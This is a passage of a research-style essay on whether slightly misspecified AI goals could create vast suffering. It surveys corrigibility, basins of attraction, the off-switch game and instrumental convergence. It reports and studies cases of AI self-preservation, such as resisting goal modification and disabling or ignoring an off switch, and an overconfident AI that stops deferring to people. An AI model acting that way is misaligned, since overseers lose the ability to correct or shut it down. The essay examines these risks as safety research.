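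They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause such a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. In their example of an AI that runs software for a company, the designers might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes, using terabytes of data for each. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of any other. They note that much worse results are possible if an AI maximizes the negative of the true goal, but those aren't the catastrophes they have in mind, so a skeptic about near misses could accept their whole theorem.

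These results also concern an AI that optimizes a fixed goal very strongly or without limit. Marklund and colleagues show that a proxy can be useful if the AI's capabilities are limited by the right amount, and Maier and colleagues call for limiting optimization for the same reason. Such limits would also help against near misses, but the near misses people fear involve an AI too powerful for anyone to restrain.

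### How low can a neglected value go?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a more useful way to separate the two kinds of outcome. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, the AI's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Any resources used for a neglected attribute could instead go to one in the AI's goal. The paper proves that if the AI settles on a final state, every neglected attribute will be at its minimum.

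The paper's main theorem is that optimizing the incomplete goal will eventually push the world down to any given level of value, however low, provided that at least one neglected attribute can fall far enough. Loosely stated, the theorem also assumes that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. For near misses, the condition that matters is how far a neglected attribute can fall.

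In one example, a website's owners care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each gets a score, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with a score of 5 for each. If the algorithm's goal includes only revenue and engagement, those two score about 7.1 each and the other two score zero, for a total of about 14. The total stays positive because the neglected attributes can't fall below zero. That limit makes sense for diversity but not for welfare, since a life can be worse than no life.

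### An example with 100 units of resources

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, and a mind that gets *c* units has a welfare of *c* − 1. A mind with 1 unit has a welfare of zero, and its life is good with more than that and bad with less. Each mind needs at least 0.1 units and can use at most 10. If the AI divides all 100 units equally among *N* minds, each gets 100/*N*, so total welfare is *N* × (100/*N* − 1), or 100 − *N*.

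The best result is ten minds with a welfare of 9 each, for a total of 90. An AI that maximizes the number of minds instead makes 1,000 that each use the minimum resources and have a welfare of −0.9, for a total of −900. A paperclip maker creates no minds and scores 0. More minds mean more welfare as long as their lives go well, so the number of minds might seem a sensible proxy, but it fails once the AI can decide how few resources each mind gets. If the minimum per mind were 0.01, the total would be −9,900, and it would keep falling without limit as the minimum shrank.

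Other errors have very different effects:

| What the AI maximizes | What it makes | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10 minds | 90 |
| Total welfare, overestimated by 0.5 per mind | 10 minds | 90 |
| Total welfare, overestimated by 1.01 per mind | 1,000 minds | −900 |
| Number of minds | 1,000 minds | −900 |
| Number of minds, each with at least 0.95 units | 105 minds | About −5 |
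| Number of "minds", including programs that cost 0.01 and feel nothing | 10,000 programs | 0 |
| Paperclips | No minds | 0 |

The second and third rows support both sides. An AI that overestimates every mind's welfare by some amount *e* calculates the total as 100 − (1 − *e*)*N*. As long as *e* is below 1, it makes as few minds as possible, exactly as a perfect AI would. Once *e* passes 1, it rates even a mind with almost nothing as content, so it makes as many as it can. In this example, value stays the same until *e* reaches 1 and collapses once *e* passes it. The change might be more gradual in a more realistic model, but designers could still see good results from a flawed goal and conclude that the flaw was harmless.

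In the fifth row, the AI has a rule that every life must be worth living but sets the threshold slightly too low, so the result is just below zero. Rules like this could make bad near misses much milder even if they were slightly wrong.

In the sixth row, a second mistake can cancel the first. If the AI's idea of a mind is loose enough to include programs that feel nothing, and those take fewer resources to make, it will make them instead. This is one of the better reasons to expect emptiness. The −900 depends on the least resource-intensive things that satisfy the AI's goal being sentient and having bad lives. They might instead feel nothing or be mildly content, and nobody knows enough about how minds work to say which is most likely.

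An AI that measures welfare correctly but ignores variety might make ten identical minds with a total welfare of 90. Someone who thought that exact copies added nothing would count only one of them and value this future at 9, a tenth of what it could have been but still above zero. Ignoring contact with reality would also leave the value above zero if the minds enjoyed their illusions. These omissions become dangerous only when they affect how the minds feel. For example, an AI that didn't understand boredom could make minds that get bored, and endless repetition might make them miserable.

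An omission can therefore turn the total negative if the AI still has a reason to create minds and the omission leaves some of them with bad lives. This can happen when the goal leaves out welfare, measures it badly enough, or applies it to only some minds. It usually can't happen when the goal leaves out only consciousness, because unfeeling programs would satisfy the goal just as well, so the AI would have no reason to create feeling minds unless they took fewer resources.

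## Would an AI that values welfare correct its own mistakes?

In the example with 100 units of resources, an AI that overestimated every mind's welfare by 1.01 made 1,000 miserable minds and rated them all content. Skeptics can reply that a mistake like this wouldn't last. An AI that values welfare needs accurate beliefs about whose lives go well in order to promote it, so it has a reason to seek them. Its beliefs improve as it becomes more capable, and an AI able to fill the universe with minds would be extremely good at finding things out and would have an enormous number of unhappy minds to study. It would eventually discover its mistake and either change those minds or stop making more. If so, a system that aims at happiness wouldn't keep producing misery, and MisconfiguredMinds would be temporary.

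This reasoning does not apply to SignFlip. An AI that minimized welfare would count the misery it found as success, and more accurate beliefs would only help it produce more.

### Two ways to value welfare

An AI might value welfare itself and treat its current idea of welfare as a guess. Or its goal might be a fixed internal definition, such as "minds that report contentment", which its designers equated with welfare. The two AIs behave alike until they learn that the minds they made are miserable despite reporting contentment.

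An AI that values welfare itself then has a reason to change course, but an AI with the fixed definition has only learned something about how people use the word "happy". It may understand exactly what its designers meant and predict how horrified they would be, but its goal was always the reports, so it has no reason to stop. Similarly, people know that sexual desire exists because it led to children, yet they use contraception.

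An AI with a fixed definition would also tend to resist correction from outside. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems will protect their goals from modification. An AI whose goal is to produce contented reports would resist being given a different goal because it can predict that it would then produce fewer of them. Omohundro also expects such systems to protect the way they measure success, but this wouldn't guard against false reports if the reports themselves were the goal, because the AI would have no use for knowing whether they were true.

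Omohundro mentions exceptions, and researchers have since tried to build some. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates. The AI gets that score even when it accepts an update, so it gains nothing by resisting. The method worked in small simulated worlds and on language models that were given it as an instruction in a prompt. It could remove an AI's reason to resist correction, but someone would still have to notice the misery and correct the goal.

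The instability argument therefore needs the premise that training would produce an AI that values welfare itself. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* offers some support for this. Today's AIs grasp human concepts very early in training, which may help shape their motives. A system that already had the concept of welfare when its goals formed could acquire a goal about welfare, instead of forming a substitute from whatever earned reward. But if cheerful reports and good lives always went together in training, the AI could still learn the wrong goal, as the AI in the coin game did.

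### Basins of attraction

A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. If good outcomes have a broad basin, developers don't need to design an AI exactly right, because one that starts close enough will reach a good outcome on its own.

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. His 2017 essay *Corrigibility* uses the term broadly, to mean an AI's willingness to accept correction and to keep people informed and in control. He proposes AIs that act on their overseer's short-term preferences. Such an AI turns off when the overseer presses the off switch because the overseer wants it to. Most agents would build successors that shared their own preferences, including any distortions. But a corrigible agent with a slightly distorted idea of what its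 overseer wants still knows that the overseer would rather have the distortion fixed, so it helps to fix it. Christiano compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of a balance beam.

He also thinks it is fairly easy to get into the basin. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of a person to predict that they want the off switch to work and don't want the AI to lie to them, and these predictions should get better as AIs become more capable. He grants that some small changes to an AI's design would still push it out of the basin.

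But Christiano makes an exception for AIs that accept correction only as a means to long-term values they share with their overseer. He thinks even a slight difference between their values would turn such an AI and its overseer into adversaries. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds has a long-term goal of its own that is slightly wrong. His basin would protect people who built an AI to follow an overseer, but might not protect those who directly gave an AI a slightly wrong goal.

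A pair of essays on LessWrong makes a stronger claim that would also cover MisconfiguredMinds. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* argues that any capable, roughly aligned AI will conclude that it should correct itself if it understands four points: that fallible people made its goals, so the goals may be wrong; that those people would want its goals to match their values; that matching them is the correct design, so any mismatch is a defect; and that their wishes come first when they conflict with its own. The author states this argument in 231 words and compares an AI that lacks it to an aircraft designed without wings. If this is right, developers could get many details of human values wrong and still expect the AI to fix them.

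The sequel, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, breaks the reasoning into more than twenty steps and addresses the problem of goal preservation. An AI will always reject a proposed new goal if it judges by its current one, and always accept it if it judges by the new one. Neither result is informative, so the AI should instead investigate which goal is closer to what its makers would have wanted.

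That is good advice for an AI that already cares what its makers wanted. The author lists this as a requirement and accepts that an AI with no interest in human wishes is outside the basin. An AI with a fixed definition of happiness could follow all the steps, agree that its makers would call its goal a defect, and keep the goal. The author's evidence from GPT-4 has the same weakness. When asked whether people would want an AI with mistaken goals to correct those goals, GPT-4 said yes and explained why. The author took this as a sign that GPT-4 was already in the basin, but an AI can know the right answer without wanting to act on it.

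Jeremy Gillen doubts that engineers could get an AI safely into a basin of attraction by trial and error. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, he imagines shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and drag, but once the builders have fixed those, they have to work out the remaining dangers from theory. The storm stands for what an AI faces after it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own goals. Developers can train away the bad behavior they see, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test. Gillen considers this approach almost certain to fail, though he admits that searching for possible flaws can lead someone to overestimate the risk.

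An AI's mistaken idea of happiness could easily go unnoticed in testing, because early systems would have few opportunities to create minds. Still, Gillen's argument concerns whether people can keep correcting an AI. If they lose that ability, the result could just as well be extinction as a future full of suffering.

### When a learner stops listening

Some researchers have tried to build an open-ended goal directly by making an AI uncertain about what people want and letting it learn from them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed that such an AI can have a reason to let a person turn it off.

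Suppose an action is worth either 10 or −10 to people, and the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it is worth 10. If the AI acts at once, the expected value is 2. If it turns itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the action to a person who knows the answer, the value is 10 when the action is good and 0 when the person stops it, for an expected value of 6. Even if the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, the expected value of asking is 5.

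The incentive to ask shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. If *p* is the AI's probability that the action is good and *e* is the person's error rate, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and asking is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Acting is better once *p* is greater than 1 − *e*. If the error rate is 10% and the AI is 95% sure, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 8.5. The AI therefore stops deferring when it trusts its own judgment more than the person's. This is sensible if its confidence is justified, but overconfidence is dangerous because the AI would skip a check that could have caught its mistake.

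The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls a related difficulty the *Problem of fully updated deference*. An uncertain AI could also avoid being turned off, learn everything it can from people and then pursue whatever goal it arrives at. Once it expects no more useful evidence, it behaves like an AI with a fixed goal. If it can foresee reaching that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the inventors of the off-switch game had recognized part of this problem. An AI with another source of the same information may prefer to disable the switch, learn and only then decide.

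*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. Its goal depends on only that one human preference, so once it has asked people and learned that the color is red, it has no further use for them.

The same post records an exchange between Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of such an absurd goal only if its designers had ruled out all the sensible ones. He added that if its final goal were slightly off, so that people got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would still do far better than on their own. Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't have to be certain, because it stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering. He also thinks any learning rule that people currently know how to state would leave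 it far from human values. The post concludes that they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that it can't correct.

Russell's 99.9% refers to the value of the outcome. An AI's definition of happiness could be almost right and still lose much more than 0.1% of the value, as happened in the resource example when the overestimate rose from just below 1 to just above it.

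In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a learner can have a wrong model that it can't correct. In his small games, an AI learns what people want from their instructions, and chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one. The risky option is worth either 2 or −50 to people, with equal probability, depending on their preferences. In one game out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the AI thinks the −50 is +54. It then believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so it takes that option no matter what anyone tells it. The error leads to disaster in 5% of all games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 people get from the best possible result.

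Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores it. If the AI must obey the switch, the game is worth playing again, with an expected value of 0.9, until the AI bypasses the point where people can press it. More evidence doesn't help either, because the AI interprets all of it using the faulty formula. Carey points out that the reassuring theorems assume the AI draws the right conclusions from what it observes.

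In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated robots that infer a person's preferences from the orders they receive. A robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot that considered irrelevant things as well erred toward obedience and still did well in the end. This suggests that giving an AI more possible values than it needs is a partial remedy.

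They also devised a test that lets a robot detect when its model is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks separately for each one whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this check, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when its model was incomplete, and just as well when it wasn't.

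This supports the skeptics, because it shows that a learner can sometimes discover that its model is wrong. But the test works by finding orders that the model can't explain, so it misses the wrong models that can explain every order.

### 10,000 cheerful reports

Suppose an AI values welfare itself and creates minds with an average welfare of −2. It estimates their welfare from their reports, which are 5 points too high on average, perhaps because its designers trained early versions of these minds to sound cheerful. Individual reports also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10.

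The reports average about +3. The random error in that average is 10 divided by the square root of the number of reports, which is 1 after 100 reports and 0.1 after 10,000. By then, the AI's estimate of +3 is 50 times that error away from the true value, so the AI considers the true value practically impossible. Collecting more reports makes the AI more certain without correcting its estimate. The test devised by Milli and colleagues wouldn't help, since the AI would expect reports of +3 from contented minds.

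Now suppose that the AI allows for the possibility that all the reports are too high or too low, typically by about 5. Its best estimate is still +3, but with an error of 5 instead of 0.1, which leaves a 27% chance that the minds have bad lives. However many more reports it collects, they won't remove this doubt. An independent check would. Suppose the AI also has 100 measurements from a different source, which are just as noisy as the reports but correct on average:

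| What the AI assumes about the reports | Estimate from 10,000 reports | Estimate after 100 independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| They are correct on average | +3, with an error of 0.1 | +2.95, with an error of 0.1 |
| They may all be off by about 5 | +3, with an error of 5 | −1.8, with an error of 1 |

The AI that doubts the reports now gets close to the truth, but the AI that trusts them barely changes its estimate. Because it rules out bias from the start, it treats the 100 checks as a small addition to 10,000 equally good reports. It could detect that the two sources disagree by far more than chance would explain, but only if its designers had given it a way to question its own assumptions.

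Doubt alone might not stop the AI from creating the minds, because its average estimate is still +3 and an AI that maximizes expected welfare would go ahead. But it would have reason to investigate first. If it could learn the true value with certainty, it would create the minds only if their lives were good, which would raise expected welfare from 3 to about 3.8 per mind. Across a galaxy full of minds, that gain would justify an enormous amount of research. The instability argument is strongest here, because an AI that valued welfare, doubted its measurements and could check them would very probably not create misery on a large scale by mistake.

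### Checking minds of a new kind

We can check whether people and animals are suffering without relying only on what they say. Someone who says they are fine may flinch, lose sleep or stop eating, and their brain may show activity that usually accompanies pain. People also share an evolutionary history with other animals, in which pain helped them avoid injury.

With digital minds, these sources may not be independent. Whoever designs such a mind determines both what it says and how it behaves, so one mistake could distort both. Theories of consciousness differ even on whether it would feel anything. According to global workspace theory, consciousness depends on how a system shares information among its parts, so a suitable program could be conscious. Defenders of integrated information theory think it depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and deny that a program on an ordinary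 computer could be conscious. People who agree that a digital mind is conscious may still disagree about whether it is suffering.

A skeptic can reasonably answer that a superintelligent AI would be a better scientist than any person and might settle these questions. But researchers test theories of consciousness largely against what people report about their own experience, and extending a theory to a new kind of mind requires an assumption that the new mind's reports can't confirm. The more closely a digital mind resembles a brain, the safer that assumption is. An AI that accidentally created human-like minds with something like depression could compare them with depressed people, but if it created very alien minds, it would have much less to compare them with.

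An AI that knew exactly who was suffering would still need some way to decide whose suffering counts. Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that designers can't leave this decision to the AI. His main example is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. The AI would consult only human wishes, so animals and digital minds would matter only as much as people cared about them after reflection. Supporters expect that people would care enough, but Moret doubts that this is safe to assume, given how humans treat farmed animals. He compares the proposal to consulting only men, or only the head of the company that built the AI, and hoping they would be fair to everyone else.

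If Moret is right, an AI could create suffering without holding any false belief that better evidence would correct. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* contains reasoning that could lead to this. It argues that an AI that wants people to treat it as a being whose interests matter is making a mistake, because it isn't alive and has no evolved interests. The minds in MisconfiguredMinds would also be artificial, so an AI that applied the same reasoning to them could fully understand their complaints and give them no weight.

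### How correction could end early

The skeptics' argument can hold even if correction is slow. Suppose an AI creates minds at a steady rate, and each mind has a welfare of −1 if it is created before the AI discovers its mistake and +1 if it is created afterward. If the AI discovers the mistake 1% of the way through the future, total welfare is still 98% of what it would have been without the mistake. The future is worse than an empty one only if the mistake lasts for more than half of it.

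The danger is that correction stops before it reaches the mistake. An AI might stop investigating because the answer seems settled, as in the example with biased reports. It might also replace itself with a version that no longer sees any need to improve. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* includes this risk among its steps.

People could end the process too. The 2022 post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* points out that a corrigible AI passes on its overseer's mistakes. It would faithfully help an overseer who gave too much weight to a current ideology, preferred flattering advisers, or used powerful AI to create new kinds of experience without knowing which are safe. Christiano's argument would therefore need a second basin of attraction, one that draws people themselves toward better values. According to the post, such a basin would also help AIs that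 learn values directly, which would reduce corrigibility's advantage.

In the comments, one reader suggests that such mistakes are disastrous only if they become permanent, and that corrigibility is meant to prevent that. The post's author disagrees, because an overseer who doesn't want to hear objections can make a mistake permanent with a corrigible AI's help. Another reader thinks the basin may be wide in some directions and very thin in others, so people would need to be careful. The author replies that hardly anyone is working on how to be careful, and gives a generous estimate of the equivalent of three full-time researchers.

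According to a further comment, this process may have more than one possible endpoint. The AI shapes the society in which people grow up, and those people then correct the AI. Over several generations, steps that each seemed reasonable at the time could lead to any of several stable outcomes, including some that people today would find appalling but that nobody living then would ask to correct.

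## Would an AI have any use for suffering?

An AI that never corrects its goal still needs a reason to create minds that suffer. In SignFlip, suffering is the AI's goal. With almost any other goal, the AI would have a reason to create suffering only if it helped achieve that goal, and skeptics doubt that it would.

The skeptics' argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that an agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if it is dead. Most writers use instrumental convergence to argue that a powerful AI would be dangerous whatever its goals. Skeptics about near misses point out that nothing on Bostrom's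 list requires suffering. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's well-known summary of the danger, that an AI could destroy people without hating them, simply because it had other uses for their atoms. Such an AI would have no further interest in people once it had killed them.

Philosophers disagree about how much instrumental convergence can predict. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow models an AI with randomly chosen desires and finds that it would tend to protect those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. He finds no similar tendency to seek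 survival, resources or greater intelligence. Tarsney sees some truth in the claim that most agents would want power, but thinks it predicts behavior best when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. People who worry about near misses have this kind of AI in mind.

These doubts barely weaken the skeptics' case. An AI that gathered fewer resources would build less of everything, including minds. Thorstad's distinction also means that anyone who thinks an AI would use suffering has to show not only that suffering would be useful, but also that the AI would choose it over the alternatives. But Gallow proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favor each of them. Some possible goals would therefore make suffering worth producing, and skeptics can only argue that an AI is unlikely to have one of them.

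### What suffering costs

A suffering mind is a specific arrangement of matter that takes energy and computation to run. An AI with no interest in minds would build one only if it did some job better or with fewer resources than an unfeeling machine. Such an AI would also have no reason to keep people alive in misery. A commenter on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* expects most would-be dystopias to end in extinction fairly quickly, because humans would be a burden to whoever was competing for power. Even DiGiovanni lists incentives among the general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable, since most intelligent agents would want to use the future for something other than suffering.

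Some people who make this argument also expect useful work, such as running factories, to take up very little of the computation in a mature future, and only part of that work to involve anything sentient. Most of the remaining computation would go to whatever the agents in control valued for its own sake. On this view, nearly all the happiness or misery would come from agents that set out to create minds, because deliberate optimization can produce far more of either than work does as a side effect.

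This is reassuring about accidental suffering, but it makes errors in an AI's terminal goals more important. If 1% of all computation does useful work, a tenth of that work is sentient, and the sentient part has a welfare of −1 per unit of computation, then the average over all computation is −0.001 per unit. An AI that tried to create happy minds but got happiness slightly wrong might spend 90% of its computation on minds with a welfare of −0.1 per unit. The average would then be −0.09, which is 90 times as bad even though each unit of sentient computation is only a tenth as bad.

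Sotala and Gloor discuss a related argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. If intense pleasure and intense suffering take equal amounts of energy to produce, and civilizations spend some of their resources on producing one or the other, even a weak preference for pleasure would leave the universe with more happiness than misery. The argument fails if a single AI that doesn't value happiness controls everything. It also doesn't rule out MisconfiguredMinds, where the attempt to produce pleasure causes the misery.

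### Workers that feel pain

The most discussed exception to the skeptics' argument is sentient subroutines, which are robots, programs or parts of a larger AI that do useful work and can feel. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain guides behavior, and that evolution may have produced it because it was the simplest way to do that. An AI that built worker robots might find the same solution and have no reason to avoid it.

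They also explain why such workers might feel more misery than happiness. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escaping when afraid. In her account, positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's own skills and relationships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have little use for positive emotions. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor adds that sentient workers may be more likely if several AIs coexist, because they would have to model one another and react under time pressure.

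One objection is that most of an AI's work might not need minds. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* suggests that a paperclip maker would need adaptable intelligence to set up factories on different planets, but that simple machines could then run them, with few accidents and no hunger or predators to deal with. The essay quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who notes that people are most conscious when they are learning something new. A superintelligent AI that had already mastered everything might work with as little conscious attention as an experienced driver on a familiar road. The essay makes an exception for an AI with a complicated goal. People value novelty, so a future that reflected human values might contain much more thinking, and more sentience, than one full of paperclips.

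The forum commenter who expected most dystopias to end in extinction also doubted that pain would be useful to an agent that is already generally intelligent. Such an agent can work out that it needs to survive and can rewrite itself, so it doesn't need pain to keep it away from danger. Someone replied that fierce competition for resources would bring back something like evolution, which produced pain in the first place. The first commenter thought this would come too late, because the competitors would already be able to reason. The first commenter also disagreed that failing at a goal always feels bad, since people sometimes try things on a whim and don't mind when they fail.

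These objections rest on the assumption that a very capable AI would design its workers deliberately. Today's AI systems get much of their behavior from training with rewards and penalties. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* examines how such training affects language models internally. Han and colleagues trained models to navigate a text-based maze where some tiles earned a reward and others a penalty, marked by emojis with no obvious good or bad meaning. They then extracted the pattern of internal activity associated with penalties. Adding this pattern during other tasks made the models refuse and backtrack more often, choose more negative words and report less confidence in their answers. It had the same effects on models that had never been through the maze. The researchers concluded that training had drawn on an existing representation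 of how well the model was doing relative to its goals.

If so, something like displeasure might arise in trained systems without anyone intending it. But Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that patterns like this one could instead represent a preference, a judgment that things are going badly, or the feelings of a character the model is playing. Displeasure normally motivates an agent to stop or avoid whatever causes it, and Williams finds only weak evidence that these patterns have this effect. Even a state with all the effects of displeasure might not be conscious.

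*Engineering Sentience* (2025) argues that one functional kind of sentience seems relatively easy to build, but that people who know what produces it can avoid building it inadvertently. In one of its examples, an agent that receives a pain signal checks itself for damage. If it finds none, the signal stops affecting its reasoning, so the agent doesn't have pain as we know it. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested minds that respond to "gradients of bliss", moving from less pleasure toward more without ever suffering.

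An AI indifferent to suffering would use minds that suffer only if they worked at least as well as minds that don't and required no more resources. DiGiovanni treats the difficulty of designing capable minds that don't suffer as the main uncertainty. If it is very easy, suffering workers are unlikely by default, but if it is difficult, some agents won't make the effort.

The danger from sentient workers is at least as great with a wide miss as with a near miss, because an AI with unrelated goals wouldn't give up any efficiency to spare its workers. Gloor expects an AI that cared about suffering to accept slightly less efficient robots and to make them happy most of the time. In some near misses, the AI would lack this restraint. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that cares only about humans and ignores its own subroutines. They also imagine an AI that wants as many happy lives as possible and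 accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. It might send out robots that suffer because designing ones that don't would take too long. But if its idea of happiness was correct, the happy lives it later created could far outweigh the robots' suffering.

### Experiments and simulations

An AI might also cause suffering to learn something, even when its goal is benevolent. Thorstad recounts a story by Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives tumors to every living person because that is the fastest way to test treatments.

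Thorstad doubts that an advanced AI would follow an instruction so literally. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence against Russell's story, although an AI can give the right answer without having the right goal. The suffering would also last only as long as the research, so it would not by itself make the whole future worse than an empty one.

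Research could cause far more suffering if it never ended and took place inside computers. Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for an AI's mistreatment of sentient minds inside its own computations. For example, an AI might simulate people to study psychology and then delete them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to predict what other civilizations are like and avoid dangerous encounters with them. DiGiovanni notes that a sufficiently detailed simulation could contain generations of animals that really suffered, and that preventing their suffering would take effort and make the results less accurate.

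The computing power needed for such detail limits how many simulations an AI could run. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, simulating a planet exactly would probably take a computer at least as large as the planet, so an AI that controlled billions of planets could simulate at most billions of worlds. It would more likely use rough models, as ecologists already do, and simulate in detail only what mattered most, which unfortunately might be living things. Some complex systems may also be impossible to predict without simulating them step by step.

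Nobody knows whether a simulated animal would feel anything. Gloor thinks even a 5% chance would matter a great deal because there could be so many of them. Speed could also add to the amount of experience. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions about sentient software, says that a digital mind might fit many lifetimes of experience into a few hours. A skeptic can accept all this and reply that high stakes are no evidence that an AI would need the simulations.

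The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay offers what it calls "made-up estimates" of how much suffering an AI with unrelated goals would cause, compared with a human-inspired one. These are three of the items, in arbitrary units:

| Source of suffering | AI with unrelated goals | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and research simulations | −80 | −60 |
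| Simulations valued for their own sake | Not listed | −100 |

The estimated suffering from subroutines and research totals −100 for the AI with unrelated goals and −90 for the human-inspired one. The human-inspired AI might need more sentient workers because human values are more varied, but its empathy would limit its experiments. The guesses are so rough that the two totals are effectively the same, so these uses of suffering give no reason to single out near misses.

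The −100 in the last row comes from things people might want for their own sake, such as violent games with conscious characters. According to the essay, most such simulations probably wouldn't contain intense suffering, but there could be so many of them that the bad ones would add up. The essay treats near misses as a further possibility and gives no number for them.

### Threats against an agent that cares

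A threat to cause suffering is useful only against someone who wants to prevent it. DiGiovanni describes conflicts in which AIs fail to reach a compromise and one of them creates suffering as a tactic, even though none of them wants suffering for its own sake. For example, an AI competing with an aligned AI for control of the future might threaten to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless the aligned AI gives up its resources.

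Skeptics can answer that carrying out a threat wastes resources and leaves everyone worse off, so intelligent agents should prefer a deal. DiGiovanni accepts that they would have this incentive, but points out that the sides in human wars have it too. Political scientists have explained how even rational opponents can end up fighting, for example because each side conceals its strength or cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises.

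Suppose a rival uses a threat to demand 20 units of resources, and would lose 5 by carrying it out after a refusal. If *p* is the chance that the target gives in, the rival expects to gain 20*p* − 5(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 20%. Rivals that reason this way won't threaten a target they know will never give in. But a rival that wrongly puts the chance at 30% expects to gain 2.5 units, so it makes the threat. If the target then refuses, the rival may carry out the threat to protect its reputation.

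The danger from threats depends on the target's values. Threatening to create suffering would have no effect on a paperclip maker. A rival could threaten to destroy its paperclips, but carrying out that threat wouldn't require creating any minds. Gloor notes that only an AI with aligned values would provoke a threat of suffering.

Threats are therefore a reason to think successful alignment carries its own risks, but they don't show that near misses are especially dangerous. A perfectly aligned AI would be at least as good a target as a slightly flawed one, and people could be targets too if they controlled something an AI wanted. A single AI with no rivals would face no threats unless it met another civilization in space.

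Some precautions against bad outcomes could make threats more likely. Sotala and Gloor consider giving an AI a simple backup goal in case its main one fails, but warn that if the backup goal were reducing suffering, other AIs would have a reason to create suffering to control that AI. They think Yudkowsky's proposal to keep a full description of human values out of early systems would reduce the risk, because an AI that can't identify the worst outcomes is harder to threaten with them.

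### The comparison with factory farming

Factory farming is the usual example of how suffering can become widespread without anyone wanting it. According to DiGiovanni, by 2020 people were killing about 70 billion land animals a year for meat. They keep animals in bad conditions because it is a cheap way to produce food, not out of malice. DiGiovanni says much the same about slavery, in which most of the suffering was a by-product that slaveholders tolerated because they gave the victims too little moral consideration.

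The comparison refutes the claim that large-scale suffering requires someone who wants it, and shows that ordinary goals can make such suffering profitable for a long time. But Sotala and Gloor cite an optimistic reading by Ben West, who calls people "not evil, just lazy" and thinks cheap meat grown from cells could end the farms. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labor. West accepts that efficiency could also cause suffering, for example in game worlds full of sentient characters.

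The comparison with farming has several weaknesses as a guide to what an indifferent AI would do. Farmers started with animals that could already suffer, and had no way to produce meat without them. An AI could design its workers from scratch and leave out the capacity to suffer if it served no purpose. Farms also need the animals' bodies, while an AI making paperclips would need only its workers' labor. But the comparison may also be too optimistic. Many people object to cruelty to animals, and they can change laws and buy other food. An indifferent AI would have no such objections, so nothing would stop it from using suffering workers if they needed the fewest resources.

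### Minds as the product

The comparison is least useful for MisconfiguredMinds. Farm animals are a means of producing meat, so a better means can replace them. In MisconfiguredMinds, the AI wants the minds themselves. Better technology would let it make more of them, and the AI would replace them with unfeeling machines only if its idea of a mind was loose enough to include those.

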